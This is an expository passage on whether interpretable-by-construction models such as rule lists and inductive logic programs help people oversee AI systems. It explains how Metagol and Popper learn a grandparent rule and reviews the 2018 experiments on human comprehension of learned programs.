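# Do Interpretable-by-Construction Models Improve Human Oversight? The Experimental Evidence

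## What is claimed for readable models, and how the claim can be tested

In machine learning, a computer works out from examples how to make a prediction or decision, instead of following a procedure that a programmer wrote by hand. The result is called a model. The most capable models today are neural networks, which consist of an enormous set of numbers that nobody can usefully read through. Other learning methods produce a list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, a short formula or a logic program. These are called interpretable-by-construction models, or readable models for short, because a person can read the actual procedure the computer follows.

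People who favour readable models often also claim that such models improve safety by improving human oversight, which means checking an AI system to notice, stop or correct its errors. This is a claim about what people manage to do, so only evidence about people can settle it, even if it sounds almost self-evident.

### A model that fits in four lines

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a complete model for predicting whether a person will be arrested within two years. In slightly different words it runs:

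1. If age is 18 to 20 and sex is male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if age is 21 to 23 and there are two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS algorithm produced this list from Florida data. A reader starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits, which is all the model does to make a prediction. A 22-year-old with two prior offences meets line 2, so the model predicts an arrest, but a 30-year-old with the same record reaches line 4.

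A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, starts from a model that people cannot read, a "black box". A separate method then produces an account of the model's outputs, often by training a second, simpler model to imitate them. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call this "post-hoc rationalisation" and contrast it with "introspective" explanation, which comes from the process that made the decision. They warn that users may have no way to tell which kind they are seeing. They also point out that anyone can print all the weights and activations of a neural network, but that the printout, though exact, is useless for all but trivial problems. A readable model therefore has to be not only exact, which follows from how it is made, but also understandable, which depends on the reader.

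CORELS pursues reach by keeping its lists short. It looks for the list *f* that minimises

error(*f*) + λ × size(*f*),

where error(*f*) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, size(*f*) is the number of rules, and λ is the price of a rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The formula counts rules and contains no measurement of any reader, so brevity stands in for ease of understanding.

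### Rudin's case

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanation rests almost entirely on logic. An explanation that matched a black box completely could replace it, so one that cannot replace it must misdescribe it somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the user gets a wrong explanation one time in ten, without knowing which time.

Even if an explanation matches a black box's outputs almost perfectly, it may not show how the black box works, since two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an explanation could use race to reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the black box never used it. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score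 that US courts use. ProPublica built a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may depend on race, but Rudin's point is that a model of its outputs could not show this.

Models with more inputs also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, compared with about 3% for a form with three.

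Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or number of arrests). On records from Broward County, Florida, the four-line list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives. In Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York City, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding faults in the data and trying again.

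Other evidence mostly supports a modest version of this claim. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which opaque ensembles (many models combined) were only slightly more accurate than readable models. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability from a recent comparison of additive models. Their own benchmark, of sixteen readable methods on 216 real-world datasets, includes no black-box models, so it cannot test the trade-off directly. They did find that methods that optimise for sparse, compact structure take significantly longer to train. All of this evidence comes from tabular data. For images, Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains and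 that interpretability is much harder to define.

Part of Rudin's argument is a prediction about what people will notice. One example is a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Rudin asserts that this fault would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation. That may be right, but finding out whether people will notice a fault requires watching them use the model, which isn't needed to establish that the model is faithful and accurate.

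### Several properties under one name

There is a prior difficulty about what "readable" means. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers declared models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated four properties that they had been running together:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output.
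- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it converges to a unique solution.
- *Post-hoc interpretability*: people can extract useful information from the model afterwards, whether or not they know how it works.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Mathematicians understand the training of a linear model well, yet nobody can simulate one with thousands of inputs. Its weights can also be misleading, because the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or a weak immune system. One path through a large decision tree is easy to follow, but the whole tree is hard to hold in mind. Lipton concludes that rule systems and trees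 are not intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Rudin has written that interpretability is specific to a domain and has no all-purpose definition. Two studies can therefore both report on "interpretability" but measure different abilities. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability by asking multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves as one variable changes over an interval. No standard protocol exists for measuring either. Large benchmarks tend not to test people at all. Billa and colleagues, for example, use structural proxies such as tree size because, they argue, much of interpretability depends on subjective human judgement.

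### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie, an early British researcher in artificial intelligence, had proposed in 1988 a standard that gets round the vocabulary. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, restate it as three criteria of increasing strength:

- *Weak*: the learner's predictions improve as it receives more data.
- *Strong*: the learner also puts what it has learned into symbolic form.
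- *Ultra-strong*: the learner also teaches the result to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

Most machine learning meets the weak criterion. Anyone can check the strong one by looking at the output, and a program with 200 conditions passes as easily as one with three. Inductive logic programming (ILP), a family of methods that take examples and background knowledge and output a logic program, meets the strong criterion by design. The ultra-strong criterion compares people's performance under two conditions, so inspecting the program is not enough to test it. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to apply it before their own, some thirty years after Michie wrote, and attributed this to the lack of a workable definition of comprehension.

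They took their definition from the reading tests that schools give to children. Participants study a program briefly, lose sight of it, and then classify new cases that the experimenter picks at random. Their mean accuracy is the comprehension score. Write *E* for a set of examples, *M(E)* for the program a machine learned from them, and *S* for the population of people. The explanatory effect is then

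C(*S*, *M(E)*) − C(*S*, *E*),

the score of people who studied the program minus the score of people who studied only the examples. Michie's criterion requires a positive number. Nothing guarantees one, and Lun Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, reports a case in which a learned theory left people significantly worse off than learning unaided.

This has two weaknesses as a measure of oversight. Participants answer from memory, while an overseer would normally have the model available, and the comparison group has no model at all. A positive effect shows that people learned something about the task from the rule, but not whether they would supervise a readable model any better than a black box with the same outputs.

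### What an overseer has to do

The EU's AI Act provides one list of the abilities that oversight requires. Under the Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The article mentions interpretation tools but does not require a readable model.

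These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were late.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe an overseer as someone who monitors a system and intervenes when necessary. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They treat monitoring as signal detection, a search for cues that something is wrong. Cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervening then requires authority, skill and a feasible action. A readable model most obviously helps by making cues available, but they write that explanations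 and transparency "do not guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention".

An experiment can test only a piece of this at a time. The pieces look as follows for the four-line arrest model.

| Task | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the model's output for a given case | Works out that a 22-year-old with two prior offences gets "arrest" |
| Applying the rule | Uses the rule to judge new cases, with the truth as the standard | Forecasts arrests with the list as a guide |
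| Following correct output | Accepts the output when it is right | Leaves a sound prediction alone |
| Error detection | Notices that the output is wrong for a case and departs from it | Rejects a prediction that rests on another person's criminal record |
| Validation | Judges before use whether the model guarantees acceptable behaviour | Asks whether a man with no record could ever get "arrest" |
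| Correction | Changes the model so that the error stops | Rewrites line 1 and checks the effect on the lines below |

Someone can be good at one of these and poor at another. Simulation and application give the same answers as long as the rule is correct, but a person who perfectly simulates a wrong rule and trusts it will make exactly the model's mistakes.

To detect an error, a reader needs knowledge from outside the model. If a clerk enters five prior offences for a 40-year-old who has none, line 3 applies just as written, and simulating it will only confirm the output. But the reader can see which entry decided the case and could check it. Rudin gives the related example of COMPAS, which ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Many judges may not know this, and a transparent model would make the omission visible. However, a tidy rule may also make a wrong output seem sensible,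 and time spent on the rule is time away from the case, so argument alone cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

There is a trade-off between following a model and detecting its errors. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An overseer who accepts every output ends with 90 right answers. Another catches five of the ten errors but also overturns eight correct outputs, and ends with 87, a worse result despite better error detection. Gaube and colleagues therefore rank synergy, where person and machine together outperform either alone, as more demanding than error detection.

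Validation concerns every case the model could be applied to, including those nobody has seen. Reading the arrest model shows in seconds that every man of 18 to 20 gets "arrest", with or without a record, while a woman of 19 with three prior offences does not. Someone who had checked a hundred outputs one by one might never have compared those two cases. Reading therefore plausibly helps more with validation than with single cases, though bad cases get harder to find as the model grows. Correction also requires a better rule. In an ordered list, changing one line can also change which cases reach later lines: if line 1 is deleted, young men with more than three prior offences still get "arrest", now from line 3.

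### What a fair test needs

Which claim an experiment can test depends on its control group. For Michie's criterion, the control group should see only the training data. To test the claim about oversight, the control group should see the same model's outputs, either alone or with a post-hoc explanation, but not the model's inner workings.

The predictions must also be identical in every condition. If the readable model and the black box differ in accuracy, their users' performance will differ for reasons unrelated to readability.

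A test of oversight must include some wrong model outputs. If the model never errs, a participant who accepts everything gets full marks, and the test cannot detect over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. Choosing how many errors to include is harder. Real overseers may watch a system for hours between failures, and Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring. A half-hour session with many planted errors may therefore overstate how well people would oversee a system in practice.

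Finally, the experimenter has to score what participants do as well as ask what they think. Lipton observed that a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding served no obvious purpose. That ease would count as a success on a questionnaire about clarity or trust, yet the person might let through no fewer wrong outputs than before.

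## How inductive logic programming learns a rule

In inductive logic programming (ILP), the examples, the background knowledge and the learned rule are all written as logic programs. A family tree shows how ILP works, and Muggleton and colleagues used one in their experiments.

### Facts, clauses and the learning problem

*Inductive logic programming at 30*, a survey of the field (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), uses a small family as its example. Ann and Steve have two children, Amy and Andy. Amy is the mother of Amelia and Bob, and Andy is the father of Spongebob. Linda's son Gavin is Amelia's father. A logic program records these relationships as nine facts, such as `mother(ann, amy)` and `father(gavin, amelia)`. *Mother* and *father* are predicates, or named relations, and the names in brackets are the people they relate.

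A clause is an if-then rule with the conclusion written first:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

The conclusion, to the left of the `:-` sign, is called the head, and the conditions to the right are called the body. The sign means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". Capital letters are variables. So the rule means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of some Z and Z is the mother of Y.

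An ILP system receives three inputs. The background knowledge *B* holds the nine facts. The positive examples *E*⁺ are four true statements about the relation to be learned: Ann is a grandparent of Amelia, Steve of Amelia, Steve of Spongebob, and Linda of Amelia. The negative examples *E*⁻ are false statements, here only one, that Amy is a grandparent of Amelia. The task is to find a program *H* such that

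*B* ∪ *H* ⊨ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁺, and

*B* ∪ *H* ⊭ *e* for every *e* in *E*⁻.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so if everything on the left is true, the statement on the right must be true. A program that meets the first condition is complete, and one that meets the second is consistent. The clause above is consistent because it does not entail that Amy is her daughter's grandparent. It is incomplete because it accounts for Ann and Amelia but none of the other three pairs.

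A program can meet both conditions without being useful. Copying the four positive examples into *H* as facts would satisfy both, but the program would not identify Bob's grandparents. Many systems therefore look for the smallest program that fits, measured in clauses or literals. A literal is one predicate with its arguments, so the clause above has three. The usual justification is that simpler programs will do better on new cases. Cropper and Dumančić note that this is controversial, because the shorter of two programs that fit the training data equally well is not always more accurate. Preferring the shorter program because people value simplicity for its own sake is much less contentious.

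### Metagol: learning by constructing a proof

Metagol is the system that Muggleton and colleagues chose for their test of Michie's criterion. Its method, meta-interpretive learning, relies on templates called metarules, which fix the shape of a clause but leave its predicates blank. Two are enough for this example:

```
identity:  P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Y).
chain:     P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y).
```

The letters P, Q and R stand for predicates, so the templates are "second-order", meaning they have variables for relations as well as for people. Metagol fills in the templates by trying to prove each positive example.

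1. It takes the first example, `grandparent(ann, amelia)`, and looks for a way to prove it from the facts. There is none, since no fact mentions grandparents.
2. It tries the identity template. This needs a predicate Q for which `Q(ann, amelia)` is true. Neither *mother* nor *father* will do, so Metagol backtracks.
3. It tries the chain template, which needs `Q(ann, Z)` and `R(Z, amelia)`. The fact that Ann is Amy's mother gives Q = *mother* and Z = Amy. The fact that Amy is Amelia's mother then gives R = *mother*.
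4. The proof is complete, and Metagol keeps the clause it used, which is the one shown earlier.

Each of the other three examples runs through a different combination of mothers and fathers. If Metagol treated them all in the same way, it would end with four clauses:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
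grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

This program is correct, but Metagol finds a shorter one. It first looks for a solution with one clause, then with two, then with three, and each extra clause also brings a new, undefined predicate name that it may use. One or two clauses cannot cover the four examples. With three, Metagol can start from the chain template and put a new predicate, `grandparent_1`, in both blanks. To prove that Ann is a grandparent of Amelia, it now has to prove `grandparent_1(ann, Z)`, so it needs a definition for the new predicate. The identity template supplies one: `grandparent_1` holds whenever *mother* does. The next example, Steve and Amelia, fails under that definition because Steve is nobody's mother, and Metagol adds a second clause for *father*. The remaining two examples then follow without any further clauses:

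```
grandparent(X,Y)   :- grandparent_1(X,Z), grandparent_1(Z,Y).
grandparent_1(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent_1(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

Last, Metagol checks the negative example. Had the program entailed it, Metagol would have gone back and tried other proofs.

The new predicate is *parent*, but Metagol isn't given that word and numbers the predicates it invents. In predicate invention, the learned program defines a predicate that the background knowledge lacks. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the input to a meta-interpretive learner as metarules and symbols reserved for invention, along with the usual facts and examples.

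Inventing a predicate cuts the grandparent program from twelve literals to seven. The reduction grows with every generation. In the materials of Muggleton and colleagues, an invented predicate cuts the great-grandparent program from eight clauses to three. A shorter program is easier for the machine to find, but whether it is easier for a person to use has to be tested separately.

ILP systems were long poor at inventing predicates. A system has to decide when a new predicate is worth having, how many arguments it should take and whether to keep it. Metagol uses its templates and its limit on clauses to make these decisions. It invents a predicate when the program would otherwise be too long, and the template fixes the number of arguments. However, somebody has to choose suitable templates in advance. Cropper and Dumančić consider Metagol unsuitable when the user knows little about the form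 of the solution, or when predicates have more than two arguments.

### Popper: learning from failures

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced a system that needs no templates. They called it Popper, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses. The user only declares which predicates may appear in the head of a clause and which in the body. Popper then repeats three stages:

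- *Generate*: a constraint solver produces a program that satisfies all the constraints so far.
- *Test*: Popper runs the program on the examples.
- *Constrain*: if the program fails, Popper works out which other programs must fail for the same reason and excludes them.

The third stage depends on ordering programs by how general they are. Adding a condition to a clause makes the clause more specific, so it covers the same cases or fewer. Adding a clause to a program makes the program more general, so it covers the same cases or more. If a program entails a negative example, it is too general, and so is every more general program. If it misses a positive example, every more specific program misses it too.

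On the family tree, Popper might begin with the shortest kind of candidate:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
```

This clause fails in both ways, so one test removes a large part of the search. It wrongly makes Amy a grandparent of Amelia, and adding other clauses can't undo that, so Popper excludes every program that contains it. It also misses all four positive examples, and adding conditions to it can't make it cover them, so Popper excludes those versions too.

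A later candidate is the mother-of-a-mother clause, which covers the pair Ann and Amelia, misses the other three pairs and entails nothing false. Popper therefore excludes versions of the clause with extra conditions but keeps longer programs that include it, among them the correct four-clause program. Cropper and Morel prove that constraints of these two kinds never remove a solution.

Popper tries short programs before long ones. The solver looks for programs of one fixed size and moves to the next size only when none are left (*Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming*, 2025). Recent versions also have a "combine" stage, which helps with tasks like this one. Popper saves any program that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then looks for a combination of saved programs that solves the whole task (*Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)*,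 2025). All four single-clause grandparent programs qualify, so Popper can assemble the twelve-literal solution without generating it in one piece. After that, it only needs to search for a shorter solution.

For these five examples, something shorter does exist, and it is nonsense:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(W,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,V), father(W,Y).
```

The first clause makes every father a grandparent of everyone whose father is on record, including his own children. Yet the program covers all four positive examples, avoids the negative one and has only seven literals. Popper's declarations permit it if the user allows five variables in a clause, and it ranks ahead of the correct program, which has twelve literals. Adding the negative example that Andy is not Spongebob's grandparent is enough to rule it out. Metagol could not have produced these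 two clauses, because neither fits its templates. Someone who knows what a grandparent is would probably see the fault from the first clause, although the training examples do not reveal it.

### Why the search grows so fast

Cropper and Morel give a formula for the number of programs that a system like Popper might have to consider. Let *h* and *b* be the number of predicates allowed in the head and in the body, *a* the largest number of arguments, *v* the number of variables allowed in a clause, *m* the maximum number of conditions and *n* the maximum number of clauses. Writing C(*x*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *x*, the number of possible clauses is

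*c* = *h* · *v*ᵃ · [C(*b* · *v*ᵃ, 1) + … + C(*b* · *v*ᵃ, *m*)],

and the number of possible programs is C(*c*, 1) + … + C(*c*, *n*).

Suppose a program for *grandparent* can have at most four clauses, each with at most two conditions and three variables. With one head predicate and two body predicates (*mother* and *father*), each taking two arguments, there are 1,539 possible clauses and about 233 billion possible programs. The number of programs is an upper bound, and many of them differ only in the names of their variables. This is still a tiny problem, and if the user supplies eight more two-place body predicates, relevant or not, the upper bound rises to about 7.7 × 10¹⁶, some 330,000 times as many.

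Templates greatly reduce these numbers. With only the identity and chain templates, *mother* and *father* can fill the blanks in six ways, which gives 56 programs of up to four clauses, not counting those with invented predicates or clauses that refer to themselves. But Metagol cannot find the right program if the templates don't cover its shape.

### Wrong labels and missing predicates

The definition of the learning problem assumes that every example is labelled correctly. Suppose someone has wrongly recorded Linda as not being Amelia's grandparent. Popper tests the mother-of-a-father clause, finds that it entails that Linda is Amelia's grandparent, and excludes every program that contains the clause, including the correct one. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2021) explains why both Metagol and the original Popper fail on mislabelled examples, and presents a version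 of Popper with looser constraints. This version generalised better from mislabelled data but ran more slowly.

Cropper and Dumančić nevertheless call it a misconception that ILP cannot deal with wrong labels. Aleph, an older and still popular system, builds its program one clause at a time and scores each clause by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones, so a single bad label need not make learning fail. Newer systems based on Popper also accept programs that get some examples wrong. Cropper and Cerna (2025), in *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules*, rank programs by the number of training examples they get wrong and break ties by the number of literals. CORELS adds a fixed penalty for each extra rule, whereas under Cropper and Cerna's ranking, getting one more training example right outweighs any increase in length. A mislabelled example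 can therefore still add clauses that a reader has to work through.

Errors in the background knowledge get less attention. Most systems treat the supplied facts as certain, which seriously limits their use on data such as images or speech that do not translate cleanly into true-or-false statements.

The choice of predicates matters at least as much. If the user supplies *father* but not *mother*, no program can identify Ann as a grandparent. Predicate invention does not help, because an invented predicate has to be defined in terms of those already supplied. Supplying every predicate that might be relevant does not help either, because the search grows as just described, and irrelevant predicates made learning worse in experiments that Cropper and Dumančić cite. They report that ILP is often criticized for depending on hand-crafted background knowledge. This dependence also affects how to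 interpret claims about readability. The grandparent program is easy to read largely because a person had already chosen *mother* and *father* as categories and given them clear names.

Language models might take over some of this work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes new predicates with meaningful names and definitions, a logic system checks whether they are consistent and explain the examples, and the language model revises any that fail. The paper presents this as a research programme rather than a finished result, and cautions that a formal check cannot establish whether a new predicate matches anything real.

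### What recent systems can learn

Much recent work tries to make the search faster. Cropper and Cerna's system, Reducer, extends Popper by detecting clauses that contain an unnecessary condition. If the family-tree data included a predicate *person*, for example, the condition `person(X)` would add nothing to a clause that already contained `mother(X,Z)`, because every mother is a person. Reducer excludes such clauses along with the longer clauses built from them. It does the same when a condition holds for every negative example that satisfies the rest of the clause, because the condition then rejects none of them.

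They compared Reducer with Popper on 449 tasks, with a limit of 60 minutes each. Reducer was significantly faster on 96 tasks and slower on four, with no significant difference on the rest. Where it was faster, it saved 28 minutes on average, and the true saving is larger because Popper often ran out of time. In the best case, Reducer learned the legal moves of a sliding-tile puzzle in 12 seconds, while Popper had not finished after an hour. Accuracy hardly changed, rising on six tasks and falling on five.

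The accuracy figures that Cropper and Cerna report give a rough idea of what ILP can now do. They measure balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on positive and negative cases, so blind guessing scores 50%.

| Kind of task | Aleph | Popper | Reducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional visual puzzles | 54% | 92% | 92% |
| Rules of games, learned from records of play | 57% | 85% | 85% |
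| Relations between films, actors and directors | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Telling eastbound from westbound trains | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Zendo, a game of guessing a secret rule | 53% | 84% | 84% |

The gap between Popper and Reducer on trains is within the margin of error. All these tasks provide symbolic descriptions, so the scores don't measure learning from raw pictures or text.

A robotics experiment shows how many examples a more practical task can require. Borys and Stepanova (2026), in *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, used Popper to learn rules for building towers of blocks on a simulated three-by-three grid. They divided the task into three predicates: which material belongs at which height, what counts as a tower, and where towers may stand. Popper learned them in that order, and each rule became background knowledge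 for the next. The tower rule is recursive, meaning it refers to itself. A list of blocks is a tower from a given height if the first block is the right material for that height and the rest form a tower from the next height up. A single block of the right material also counts as a tower, which stops the recursion.

Getting all three rules exactly right took 243 labelled examples on average: 40 for materials, 166 for towers and 37 for sites. When Borys and Stepanova picked informative examples by hand, 77 were enough. Each example is a positive or negative case for one predicate, and a single tower can provide several, so the robot would need to see fewer constructions than examples. Training covered towers of two and three blocks, and the learned rules also worked for towers of four, at sites that had been blocked during training. The recursive rule made this possible, together with a hand-written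 rule that wood goes on the fourth level.

The conditions were favourable because a planner that followed the true rules had generated the examples, so all were labelled correctly. People had also specified the predicates, the order of learning and the limits on the search. Borys and Stepanova warn that Popper may not find a solution in a reasonable time, or at all, when it has extensive background knowledge. They also found that the robot sometimes reached its goal with slightly incorrect rules, so an overseer who checked only the finished towers would have missed those errors.

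Another approach replaces the search with a trained neural network. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a pretrained model that generates rules for new domains without retraining. Each rule is a set of alternatives, and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". People can read the rule that does the classifying, but not the network that produced it.

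### Trees, rule lists and rule sets

Other readable models usually work on a table with one row per case. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. In a rule list, such as the four-line arrest model, each rule applies only if no earlier rule did. The rules in a rule set have no order, and in the simplest kind the answer is yes if any rule fits and no otherwise. When the columns contain yes-or-no values, all three can express any classification, but one may need much more space than another. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has a job and savings, or a guarantor and a house. A rule set needs two rules, but a tree that starts with the job needs the questions about the guarantor and the house in two places, once for people without a job and once for people with a job but no savings. Rule lists handle exceptions well because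 the exception can come first, as in "penguins don't fly; otherwise, birds do". A rule set has to include the exception in the rule itself, as in "birds that are not penguins fly". On an ordinary table of people, none of the three can define *grandparent*, which depends on a third person who links the other two, and none can use recursion. An ILP system called TILDE learns trees whose questions can involve relations, though not recursion. In one of Cropper and Dumančić's examples, it learns to send a machine back to the manufacturer if a worn part is irreplaceable, otherwise to repair it if any part is worn, and otherwise to leave it alone. If this tree is written as clauses, they have to stay in order, because a machine with a worn, irreplaceable engine also meets the condition for repair.

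## A rule people could apply but not find: the 2018 experiments

Muggleton and colleagues tested people on the same grandparent rule that Metagol learns. They ran two experiments at the University of Osnabrück in 2016 and published them together in 2018. In the first, students answered questions about four family relations, and the experimenters varied how they wrote the programs. In the second, students worked on a chemistry problem that disguised the grandparent rule, and half had to look for the rule before they saw it. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, had already reported the first experiment on its own.

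### What the experimenters measured

Both experiments measured the comprehension score, which is people's accuracy on new cases "after brief study and without further sight" of the program. They used seven questions per relation, so the scores below run from 0 to 7. Muggleton and colleagues also defined four related measures:

- *Inspection time*: how long people study a program before they apply it.
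- *Predicate recognition*: how often people give the usual name to a predicate that they met under a meaningless one, for instance by calling `p` "grandparent".
- *Naming time*: how long they take to come up with a name.
- *Textual complexity*: how many times predicates, function symbols and variables occur in the program.

Counting repeats, the clause `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` contains three predicates and six variables, so its textual complexity is nine. The same count gives these totals for the first experiment's programs, with and without an invented predicate `p1` that means *parent*.

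| Relation | Without `p1` | With `p1` |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 |

The invented predicate shortens the *great-grandparent* program the most but makes the *grandfather* program slightly longer. The *ancestor* program is short in either form but hard because it is recursive. With the invented predicate, one clause makes every parent an ancestor, and the next makes X an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y.

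The experimenters expected people to score higher when the text was shorter and when they recognised the concept. They also expected low scores to go with long inspection times, and wrong names to go with long naming times.

### Familiar names and invented predicates

The first experiment began with 87 cognitive science students, all of whom had passed at least one course in the logic programming language Prolog. Three did not finish, and the experimenters excluded six who answered "don't know" to over half the questions, which left 78.

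Each student worked through the four relations in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent, ancestor. The background knowledge was a family of 17 people, given as a tree and as 21 facts. The relation in question always had the name `p`, so students had to work out its meaning from the clauses. Three things varied:

- Some students saw the predicates *mother* and *father* and ordinary first names. Others saw `q1` and `q2`, and people called `aa`, `ab` and so on.
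- Each student got the version with the invented predicate for two of the four relations.
- Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for `p` before answering the seven questions, and others afterwards.

Five of the questions asked whether `p` held for a given pair, such as Bill and Bob, and offered the answers "true", "false" and "don't know". The other two asked who `X` could be in an expression such as `p(X,bob)`, and offered four possible answers plus "don't know".

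Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for *grandfather*. There the estimated benefit was 1.55 points out of seven (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). This benefit also depended on whether the program used the invented predicate (p = 0.017). For *great-grandparent*, the estimated benefit was 1.12 points and only marginally significant (p = 0.069).

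The evidence for invented predicates is weaker. They raised scores for only some relations. The clearest case was *great-grandparent*, whose definition they shorten most, but even there the benefit appeared only among students who had meaningless names and did the naming task last. The benefit was 1.59 points and marginally significant (p = 0.09). The three factors produced eight combinations, so comparisons like this one have only about ten students in each group.

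Schmid and colleagues conclude that familiar names make programs easier to understand, and they count the prediction about shorter text as partially confirmed. Both readings are generous. Three factors and four relations give twelve simple effects to test, and if none were real, twelve independent tests would still produce at least one result below p = 0.05 nearly half the time. The claim about names is plausible anyway, and the consistent direction across the four relations lends it some support. The experiment provides only very weak evidence about invented predicates.

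Expertise may also matter. Before the main experiment, 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, who had a strong background in Prolog, tried the same material on paper. Thirteen answered every question correctly, with or without familiar names, so neither names nor invented predicates could have helped the group much. Schmid and colleagues suggest that beginners might show stronger effects than the Osnabrück students, or different ones.

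### People who could name the concept scored higher

The largest differences in the first experiment were between students who gave `p` a correct name and those who gave it a wrong one. The table shows mean scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets. The last column gives the mean for all 78 students.

| Relation | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
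| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.2 |

The gap between correct and wrong names was significant for every relation (p < 0.001). Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandson" for *grandparent*, but those for *ancestor* were typically too broad, such as "related".

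Recognising a concept may help people use it, since someone who thinks "grandparent" can look at the tree instead of tracing clauses. About a third of the Imperial students made notes on their question sheets, and some of these show that they had named the predicates first without being asked. But students who understood the program well would be better at both naming and answering, a possibility that Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge. Task order is the only factor that bears on cause, and having to think of a name first did not generally raise scores, which surprised the experimenters. Students can try to name a concept and fail, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from succeeding.

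The last column does not fit the idea that shorter programs are easier. Students did best on *great-grandparent*, which has by far the longest program in its plain form, and worst on *ancestor*, which has one of the shortest. Because everyone took the relations in the same order, practice may have helped with *great-grandparent* and tiredness may have hurt with *ancestor*. Still, novice programmers are known to find recursion difficult, and counting symbols does not measure that difficulty. A learner that minimises length, as many ILP systems do, could therefore choose a recursive program that people find harder than a longer one without recursion.

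Students who took longer tended to score lower (a moderate correlation of −0.38), although the recorded time included answering the seven questions as well as studying the program. Students who gave a correct name also thought of it faster than those who gave a wrong one, except for *ancestor*, but this difference was clearly significant only for *grandfather* without the invented predicate.

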